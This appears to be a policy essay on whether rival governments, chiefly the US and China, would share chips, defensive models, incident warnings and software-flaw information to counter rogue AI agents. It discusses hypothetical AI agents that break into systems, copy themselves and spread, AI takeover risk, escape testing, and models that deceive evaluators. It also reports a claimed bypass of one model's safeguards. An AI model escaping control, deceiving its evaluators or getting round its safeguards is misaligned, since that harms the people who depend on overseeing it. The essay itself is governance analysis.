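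The officials who wrote the rule do not seem to have considered this. The only purpose-based exemption that National Law Review describes is for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to rent computing power above the limit to test whether its models were safe would have to apply for a licence like anyone else.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions on technology that could threaten American security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said more bluntly that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Neither mentioned AI systems escaping control, so that more innocent reason for withholding chips probably had little to do with the rule.

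Domestic politics may have decided the timing of the rule. Members of Congress were questioning Nvidia about chips smuggled to China, and Rush Doshi, an official under Joe Biden quoted by VOA, thought the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had driven the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, and WilmerHale took this statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government. As in Mastanduno's cases, governments can worry about a rival's gains for years before somebody has the votes or the occasion to act.

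### Selling chips once they are out of date

Trump has suggested that the restrictions on Blackwell chips could be temporary. In an interview from Shenzhen in November, he said he would let China buy them in "two years or three years" because Nvidia would have something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Later that month he claimed that the United States was "10 years ahead of anybody because of that chip", as News' *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete* (2026) reported.

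This makes sense for a government that cares about its lead, but a Blackwell chip will be as fast in 2029 as it is now. If the fear is that somebody will train a model that can escape, the risk depends on how much computing power that takes, and a chip is no safer because Americans have a faster one. Old chips would also still be useful for monitoring and patching. If the aim were a common defence, Norland might lend Estmark new chips today to repair software, but hesitate to sell it a million old ones in three years.

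Congress may settle the question of sharing computing power first, by restricting chip exports to China. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which was not yet law. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The others would make companies track where exported chips go and tighten limits on the equipment China needs to make its own chips.

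### Do controls preserve a lead or speed up substitutes?

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule economic coercion and said it went against what Washington and Beijing had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

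Yet on the day the rule took effect, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over chips unchanged. So far, a refusal to share compute has not stopped the two governments from talking about the danger.

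Beijing has also turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in November amid Chinese restrictions on imports. This fits Waltz's view that insecure states worry about depending on others as well as about who gains more. A Chinese company that builds its data centres around American chips would struggle to maintain them if Washington stopped selling replacements. Beijing may equally have wanted to protect its own manufacturers from competition.

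The argument about whether controls work centres on those manufacturers. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, a protected home market where it can grow and improve. The Business Times called this the strongest argument against the controls. On the other side, Gregory Allen, an analyst who once worked on AI weapons at the US Defense Department, says China still finds advanced American chips hard to reproduce, partly because the United States also restricts the machines for making them. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), he adds that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China anyway, including some that went to military research organisations. Nvidia maintains it never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them.

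Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose Estmark makes 10 units of compute a year and could buy another 40 a year from Norland. If it buys them, its own output grows by 10 per cent a year. If Norland bans the sales, Estmark invests heavily in its factories and its output grows by 50 per cent a year. After four years, Estmark has 51 units a year with the ban and would have had 55 without it. After five, it has 76 with the ban and would have had 56 without it. If a lack of machines held growth under the ban to 30 per cent, Estmark would stay behind for about seven years. The dispute is largely about that growth rate, which outsiders can only guess.

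Whose chips Estmark uses also matters for a common defence. While Estmark rents or buys chips from Norland, Norland can offer them in return for better safety testing and withhold them if Estmark cheats. Once Estmark makes its own, Norland loses that influence, and probably much of its ability to track how many chips Estmark has. A ban that gains a few years might still be worth it if the danger is greatest in those years.

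### A defensive model, shared and then withdrawn

Giving someone access to a model can help them defend themselves, as giving them chips can. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a small group of companies a preview of its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers used them. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, some up to 27 years old. The preview was fairly similar to Norland's defensive model.

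A programme like this protects people outside it. If an American company uses the model to repair a web browser, a hospital in Estmark gets the repair in the next update. But foreigners need access to the model itself to protect software that only they use, such as the hospital's own booking system, which nobody in America will check. Suppose that system has 100 flaws and attackers find 40. By the formula from Garfinkel and Dafoe, the attackers can use 32 of those 40 if the hospital's engineers find only 20 flaws on their own, and 8 if the engineers have a model that finds 80.

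*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the recipients as industry partners and names no foreign government among them. The programme shows that a company will give some defenders early access to a powerful model, but it is weak evidence of whether a state would share one with a rival.

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that limited what it would do on sensitive subjects, including parts of cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to trusted partners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that on 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

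On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not work out every user's nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular AI model.

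On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

### Safeguards or the American lead?

Anthropic understood the government to be worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. The company thought the problem was narrow and the order disproportionate, and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The order could also be read as an attempt to keep a powerful tool under American control. Officials would act differently in several situations depending on which motive they had.

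| Situation | If officials were worried about the safeguards | If officials wanted to keep an American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fixes the problem | They lift the controls | They keep the controls until foreigners have something as good |
| Another American company's model has the same weakness | They restrict it too | They restrict it only if it is ahead of foreign models |
| A foreign hospital asks for closely supervised access | They allow it | They refuse if its country is a rival |
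| An ally and a rival both ask for access | They judge each by its security | They favour the ally |

The end of the episode fits a worry about safeguards better than a wish to keep foreigners behind. A government with that wish would hardly have given foreigners the models back after 18 days, when no foreign company is likely to have caught up. The worry about safeguards would also explain why Fable 5 stayed off longest, since it was the version whose safeguards mattered.

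The treatment of Mythos 5 is harder to explain this way. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a trick for bypassing the safeguards would have given them little. Yet the order barred every foreign partner from it, however trustworthy, and the first organisations to get it back were American. A government putting its own defenders first might do this, but so might officials who acted in a hurry and then restored access to the users they could check most easily.

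The order's focus on foreigners is weaker evidence of officials' motive than it seems. An American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, but officials may have singled out foreigners because export controls were the power they could use fastest. Those controls apply to foreigners, and under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export.

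The order's bar on allies is evidence against a relative-gains explanation. If Gowa is right, Washington should want British and Japanese banks to be well defended, because an ally's strength usually helps it. The order treated British and Chinese banks alike, and in practice it affected British banks more, because Anthropic had already stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in 2025. A government aiming at China would therefore have gained little from the order. The chip rules, by contrast, name the countries they target.

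A third possibility is that the order stemmed partly from an existing quarrel between Anthropic and the government. Zafar notes that the Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Publishing the government's letter would help settle the matter, as would records showing whether Anthropic changed the safeguards before 30 June and whether officials had looked for the same weakness in competitors' models. Until then, the June order is weak evidence about relative gains, and the cap on H200 sales is much stronger evidence.

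Whatever the motive, the order showed foreign users how quickly they could lose a defence that runs on somebody else's machines. American partners also went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, but their government wanted them to have it back. Suppose Estmark can build its own defence worth 6 units or rely on access to Norland's model, which is worth 10 while it lasts and nothing if Norland cuts it off. Estmark should rely on Norland only if it thinks the chance of being cut off is below 40 per cent. Before June, a government might have put that chance very low for a friendly country that had done nothing wrong.

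No general American rule now restricts the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it, and the November rule on rented chips formally removed it. A foreign government deciding whether to depend on an American model will find little to worry about in the regulations, but it will remember that a single letter was enough to impose restrictions in June.

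## Would rivals share warnings and intelligence about dangerous AI?

Norland can take back chips it has lent to Estmark or end Estmark's access to a model, but it cannot take back a warning. However, a warning usually gives away much less than chips or model access would, and some governments have warned their rivals of danger even when relations were terrible.

In March 2024, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, American officials warned the Russian government that Islamic State militants were planning an attack in Moscow. According to the Washington Post, they named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue, as a possible target. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people in the hall. The New York Times reported that the Americans had told the Russians no more than necessary because they feared revealing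 how they knew.

A warning about an AI agent would face the same difficulties. The sender would leave things out to protect its secrets, and the receiver might not believe the rest.

### What a useful warning contains

Suppose the agent breaks into the payroll system of a hospital in Norland, and within ten hours Norland's engineers know roughly how it got in. Estmark could use four kinds of information about the break-in, but it would also learn something about Norland from each.

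| What Norland reports | What Estmark can do with it | What Estmark learns about Norland |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Judge how dangerous it is and which targets to protect | Which services are fragile and, if a Norland company built the agent, what that company's models can do |
| Where the agent is | Disconnect or watch those servers | Which networks Norland can see into |
| Which weaknesses it used | Repair the same flaws | A way into any Norland machine that still has them |
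| How Norland detected it | Look for the same signs | Where Norland's sensors are and what they miss |

According to *Red Kraken*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the AI agents that entered Hugging Face in July combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. If American officials had told Beijing only that AI agents had broken into a website, Chinese engineers would not have known what to repair. But describing the flaws before anyone had fixed them would have given Chinese hackers a working method of attack.

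The agent's location can be the most awkward thing to report. If the agent is hiding in the computer systems of Estmark's defence ministry, Norland can hardly say so without revealing that it has been inside those systems itself, and Estmark may take the intrusion for preparation for an attack.

Britain had a similar problem in 1917, when its codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. They had intercepted it on a route that carried American diplomatic messages, so showing it to Washington would have revealed that Britain was spying on the Americans too. Britain obtained a second copy in Mexico City to use as a cover story, and the Americans received the telegram about five weeks after the interception. Norland could likewise wait until the agent appeared somewhere it could openly watch, but in five weeks the agent might have copied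 itself thousands of times.

Norland could safely share an account of what the agent did if a criminal gang built it. But if the agent came from Norland's leading AI company, knowing how the company had trained it would help Estmark's engineers recognise it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, advise governments to strengthen the protection of model weights and algorithmic techniques. This is sensible, but it limits what Norland could put in its report.

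### An alert, a report or a constant exchange

Norland could send Estmark a bare alert within minutes, telling it only that something serious has happened, roughly what kind of system is involved, and whom to call. Estmark could put its engineers on duty and perhaps disconnect its power stations from the internet, but it would not know what to look for.

A technical report would take hours or days and would include the flaws, the agent's usual behaviour and the addresses it had used. In a continuous exchange, each country would send the other its attack records as they came in. This protects best against an agent that changes its methods every day, but after a few months each side would know a lot about the other's networks and sensors.

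The earlier example, in which Norland holds 60 of 100 units of power, can show how Norland might choose. Suppose a bare alert cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a twentieth and costs Norland 0.1 units of power. A report cuts the risk by a fifth and costs 2 units, and a continuous exchange cuts it by 35 per cent and costs 6. These are invented figures, like the earlier ones. Norland can then expect:

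| Risk of takeover | If it keeps quiet | With a bare alert | With a report | With a continuous exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 50.5 |
| 30% | 42 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| 60% | 24 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 32.9 |

Norland sends a bare alert when the risk is 10 per cent, a report when it is 30 per cent and everything when it is 60 per cent. As with the defensive model, it shares the least early on, when the agent may be easiest to stop.

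The losses in the table assume that only Norland reveals anything, but Estmark's records would expose Estmark too. If the two exposures cancelled out, Norland would keep its 60 units, and a continuous exchange would give it 56.1 at a 10 per cent risk, the best result in that row. The exposures would cancel out only if both countries had about equally good information. If Norland had far better sensors, it would reveal more and learn less than Estmark.

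### Software flaws are the hardest thing to share

Norland can leave its sensors out of a report and give only a rough location for the agent, but it must describe a software flaw precisely to help Estmark repair it.

Norland could instead tell the company that makes the software, which would send a fix to every customer. Nearly everyone would then be safer from the agent, but Norland's spies would lose a way into Estmark's computers and everyone else's.

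The American National Security Agency (NSA) faced this choice over a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to the Washington Post, it used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May an attacker used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded money. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The NSA's secrecy had left its allies exposed, but disclosure didn't protect the hospitals either, because many hadn't installed the March repair.

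American officials now have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose each security flaw. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review, but some of the other 9 per cent may have been worth more to spies than all the disclosed flaws together.

Chinese rules make it harder to warn a Chinese company privately. Since 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its network products has had to report it to a ministry within two days, possibly before a fix exists. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry's system passes such reports to bodies including China's main civilian intelligence service. An American who warns a Chinese manufacturer should therefore assume that Chinese intelligence will also learn of the flaw.

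Better AI may reduce the value of keeping software flaws secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 secretly held flaws and methods for exploiting them. These stayed secret for almost seven years on average, and outsiders found only about 6 per cent of them in a year. If defensive models cut the average to six months, the holder of a secret flaw would have about a fourteenth as much time to use it.

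The argument for secrecy is weakest when the agent is already using the flaw. In the earlier example, Norland had 64 ways into Estmark's systems. If the agent is using three of them, Norland can disclose those and still have 61, and Estmark might have learned about the three anyway by examining its damaged machines. But the agent may find the others next, and if Norland waits until then to disclose them, its warnings will come after the agent can already use them.

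A weakness in encryption would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because whoever found it could read a rival's messages until the rival changed its systems. On 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in this area "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

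### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent described this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. The Chinese side confirmed only that the talks had covered AI.

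The two governments agreed to the channel at the Washington summit a few days later. In their published texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

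On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He still described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected them to exchange testing practices. That would go further than an alert, because each government would learn something about how the other examines its models.

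Xi and Trump promised greater cooperation on AI at Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent announced in a television interview afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

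In the same television interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the lead is the defence, anything that helps China catch up weakens it, so the United States could share warnings but little else.

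The next chance to add something is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. Tariffs may take up much of that meeting, since the two governments have not yet settled their import duties or the future of their trade truce.

### What they have left undefined or left out

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted after the Washington summit that nobody had said which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested quite different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic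 harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital.

If agents made 1,000 unauthorised entries a year and five caused serious harm, Triolo's trigger, which covers every entry, would produce about 19 notices a week. Officials might stop reading them. Chan's trigger, which requires serious harm, would produce about one notice every ten weeks, but the first might arrive only after an agent had caused harm such as the closure of a hospital.

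Governments agreed to a general duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents only after Chernobyl. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not announce the explosion for almost three days, after a Swedish power station had already detected the fallout. A convention adopted that September requires states to notify others of a release that could cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety, and to report details including the time, place and likely cause. But anyone with the right instrument can measure radiation, and no comparable instrument can detect whether an AI agent has copied itself abroad.

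Triolo thought the line would probably also need dedicated technical staff to answer it, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. He also said both governments would first have to require their own big AI companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise the governments might not know about the incidents they needed to share.

The United States has only part of such a system. A 2025 California law makes large AI developers report critical safety incidents, but they report to the state, which does not run the line to Beijing. The federal government has a voluntary accord with six companies. On 3 December they agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the month, and to announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the milestones that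 CNA lists requires a company to tell the government if a model does access systems in this way.

Stanciuc reports that the American side kept chip controls out of the September talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the issue. Leaving them out probably made it easier to agree on the channel. It is also what one would expect if Washington were worried about relative gains, since chips would strengthen China far more than warnings would.

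### A useful start, or close to the limit?

Some analysts thought the AI channel mattered more in the long run than the tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she expected no breakthrough but that even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

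McGuire was less hopeful. He thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still saw some value in the dialogue as a way for the two governments to understand the risks and build confidence. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators distrusted the American motive, saying Washington had sought the talks because it feared China was getting ahead.

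These analysts disagree more about what will happen next than about what the two governments have achieved. The optimists assume that officials who exchange small warnings will come to trust each other with bigger ones. That could happen, but small warnings are easy to exchange because they reveal little. If McGuire is right, the governments will stop exchanging warnings when a useful one would reveal something important, such as a flaw that one side's spies are still using.

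A line can also fail for reasons unrelated to its content. After the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information sent through it.

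### What American players did when the attacker was an AI

No government has yet had to decide how much to tell a rival while a runaway AI was attacking them both. The nearest thing to evidence comes from *Infinite Potential*, in which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour scenario they ran at RAND four times from the spring of 2025, with different players each time. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former American officials, including seven current or former senior decision-makers. They played the heads of American departments and agencies advising the president on national security.

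In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then the players knew that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading everywhere and taking over factories, for no known reason.

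The players' view of China depended almost entirely on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They recognised that they could hardly do both, since Beijing would be unlikely to open its networks to a country mobilising against it.

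In all four exercises, the players said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place beforehand, so that both sides would already know the danger. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. The cooperation that Smith and colleagues describe consists of talking and locking down networks, and does not include giving China a defensive model or telling it about secret flaws.

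The exercises suggest that the most valuable message on an incident channel may be "this was not us". But a government that had launched the attack would say the same. If Norland thinks there is an even chance that Estmark is behind an attack, a denial should not change that estimate. Now suppose an innocent Estmark would open its computer records to Norland's investigators 60 per cent of the time, and a guilty one only 5 per cent. If Estmark opens them, the chance that it is guilty falls from 50 per cent to about 8. To be believed, Estmark may therefore have to show Norland the kind of information it would most like to keep secret.

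Games like these can show what people would need to know and which of their plans conflict. Smith and colleagues present them as a way to explore a problem that nobody understands yet, not as a forecast. The finding about who was responsible is fairly convincing because it came up in all four groups, although 11 of the 12 players in one group were analysts.

The players' willingness to work with China is weaker evidence. They lost nothing by cooperating, and they knew for certain from the scenario that an AI was to blame, which a real government might not know for weeks. Nobody played the Chinese government, so nobody could refuse or ask for something in return. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises on AI risks that RAND has since helped to run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands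 and France, but those players were also on the same side. A harder test would put American and Chinese officials in separate rooms and make each team decide how much of its records to show the other before either knew who had attacked.

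## Which arrangements could let rivals share a defence without shifting power?

In the running example, Estmark becomes stronger mainly because it gets its own copy of Norland's defensive model. It needs protection from the agent, but it could have that without owning the model. If Norland can provide the protection without handing over the model, Norland keeps most of its advantage and has much less reason to refuse.

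### Sharing the repair and keeping the tool

Norland can run the model itself and send Estmark what it finds, such as a patch or a sign that the agent has been on a machine, like a file it always leaves behind. Estmark's engineers can use both without learning how to find the next flaw. If this lowers Norland's share from 60 units to 59 but halves a 10 per cent risk of takeover, Norland can expect about 56 units instead of 54.

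Rivals can share some defences without an agreement. Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest in *America First Meets Safety First* that the US government invest in patching open-source code on a large scale. Banks and hospitals in the US and China run many of the same open-source programs, so patches funded by the US would protect Chinese users too.

The design fails when Norland cannot see the code. Estmark's defence ministry, for example, will not send Norland its software to search, so Norland cannot patch it. Warning signs also go out of date quickly if an agent changes its habits after every break-in.

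### Letting the rival use a model it does not hold

Norland could instead keep the model on its own machines and let Estmark's engineers submit code to it. Norland would set a quota, refuse requests to write attacks, and end the service if Estmark misused it. Estmark could then protect software that only it uses.

In the earlier case where sharing cut the risk from 10 per cent to zero, Norland did better to refuse than to give the model away. Suppose hosting lowers Norland's part only from 60 to 58, and compare it with a gift for which Estmark pays 8 units:

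| What Norland does | Norland can expect | Estmark can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 54 | 36 |
| Gives Estmark the model | 50 | 50 |
| Gives Estmark the model and receives 8 units | 58 | 42 |
| Hosts the model for Estmark | 58 | 42 |

Hosting and payment come out the same, but with hosting Norland does not have to trust Estmark to pay.

But hosting may protect less well than a copy. Estmark will hesitate to submit the code that runs its power stations, since Norland could read it and keep a list of the flaws. Norland could still expect 55.7 units if the risk fell only to 4 per cent, but it would do better to refuse if the risk stayed above about 7 per cent.

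Estmark could also submit a program that both countries use and learn, from the flaws the model finds, how to break into Norland's systems. Norland can reduce that danger by reporting every flaw to the program's maker at the same time as it tells Estmark.

Estmark also worries that Norland will switch the service off, and recent American policy shows why. Bessent said in November that remote access to American chips "has been curtailed", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

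### Paying the side that loses ground

If Estmark insists on its own copy, it can compensate Norland. Any payment between 4 and 14 units leaves both better off than a refusal. The 2011 influenza framework made a similar trade, with companies promising vaccine in return for viruses.

A bank in a third country could hold Estmark's payment until independent engineers confirmed that the model worked, which would settle who goes first. But whether money can make up for lost power would remain an open question, because that is only an assumption in the calculation. A general who has lost a way into Estmark's command network may think no sum is enough, and voters in Estmark may see the payment as tribute to an enemy.

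The two governments would also haggle, and the agent would remain as dangerous as before until they agreed. The most Estmark would pay is 10 units more than the least Norland would accept, so Norland has good reason to exaggerate its losses.

Having more to trade would help rivals reach an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are cautiously optimistic about AI agreements partly because governments can bargain over many things at once. The American side kept chip controls out of the September talks, which left less to bargain with.

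### Agreeing on the result and leaving the method alone

Norland and Estmark could agree that no developer may release a model until it has failed, in 1,000 attempts, to copy itself out of a test environment. Each country would use its own methods to meet this standard, so neither would give the other any capability. A building code can similarly require a wall to hold back fire for two hours without specifying the material.

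A test like that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model never escapes in 1,000 attempts, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of escaping is below 0.3 per cent per attempt. At 0.3 per cent, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 escapes. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

The American and Chinese governments already have reason to worry about some of the same AI behaviours. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed for *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express, says that guidance from a Chinese standards committee lists among the risks models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. But the guidance does not give independent evaluators a legal right to continuing access during training. Dario Amodei,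 who runs Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-level access. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on a standard and still disagree about who confirms that a company has met it.

Vague wording can also ruin a standard. Bucknall and colleagues note that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is fairly clear. The later understanding between Trump and Xi covers "major" military operations, and an officer who approves every recommendation a machine makes is arguably involved in all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment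 firmly in command", which is looser still.

Standards suit rivals with similar skills, because a standard doesn't help a country that doesn't know how to meet it. If Estmark cannot build a model that passes, it has to stop building or break its promise.

### Exchanging a little at a time

Suppose Norland would lose 10 units by handing over everything at once and getting nothing back. If it splits the exchange into ten stages and waits for Estmark to reciprocate after each, it risks only about 1 unit at a time.

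Sharing the defence in instalments deals with cheating but does very little about relative gains. If Estmark would gain 10 units of power from the whole exchange, it still gains 10 when the exchange is split up. Instalments help with relative gains only by letting Norland watch how Estmark uses the early ones and stop if it objects.

On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Gorbachev responded on 5 October by announcing similar steps. The two sides had no treaty or inspectors, but either could have sent its weapons back if the other had cheated.

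Norland cannot take back a program once it has shared it, so sharing in small steps suits attack records better than models. A record of last month's break-ins soon loses most of its value, so either side can stop sending records without having given away a lasting advantage.

### Putting the defence in neutral hands

The model could also belong to neither country. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that the parties to an agreement build and guard together, where computers process each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. They propose it for checking compliance, but the same kind of data centre could run a defensive model. Estmark could then submit its power-station code without letting Norland read it.

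Rivals have run joint projects before. Bucknall and colleagues mention the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion project, though ITER is nine years behind schedule. Harack and colleagues consider pooled projects among the easiest agreements to verify, because members can usually see enough to tell whether anyone is misusing the resources.

Requiring both governments to approve each use of the model could stop either from turning it on the other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals under which a training run starts only after every party has signed for it cryptographically. If hunting agents needed both governments' signatures, Estmark could stop Norland from sending them into Estmark's telephone system, but it could also stop Norland from sending them after the real agent. If each government independently approved 90 per cent of urgent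 requests, only 81 per cent would receive both approvals.

The building also has to be in some country, which could seize it. The two sides must also settle who gives up what first, and an earlier plan for a custodian broke down over that question. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, but it would give up its own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, because otherwise it would have had to accept inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic weapons.

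The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on the smaller job of checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one at a time as possible models for AI. One difficulty is that inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, but a similar check would not reveal that someone had stolen a program by copying it, because the original stays in place.

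### Releasing it to everyone at once

If Norland releases a patch to every country at the same time, no other country gets a head start. In 2008 an American researcher, Dan Kaminsky, found a flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. He worked secretly with the main software makers, and they released patches on the same day in July. He had hoped to keep the details secret for a month, but they leaked in about two weeks.

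An uneven release can make rivals suspicious. In January 2018, the public learned of serious flaws in most modern processors. Intel had already told a small group of customers, including Chinese companies, but not the US government, according to the Wall Street Journal. This raised the worry that Beijing could have learned of the flaws first and used them.

Simultaneous release still favours whoever installs fastest. If Norland patches its machines in 5 days and Estmark takes 30, Norland can exploit the flaw against Estmark for 25 days without being exposed to it. Anything released to everyone also reaches criminals. The method works well for patches and warning signs but is very poorly suited to sharing a model that can also attack.

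### What could inspectors check?

Hosting, standards and custodians all limit how much power moves, so each works only if both sides believe the limits are holding. Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify six examples of AI agreements, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions such as rapid progress in algorithms:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious work? |
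|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

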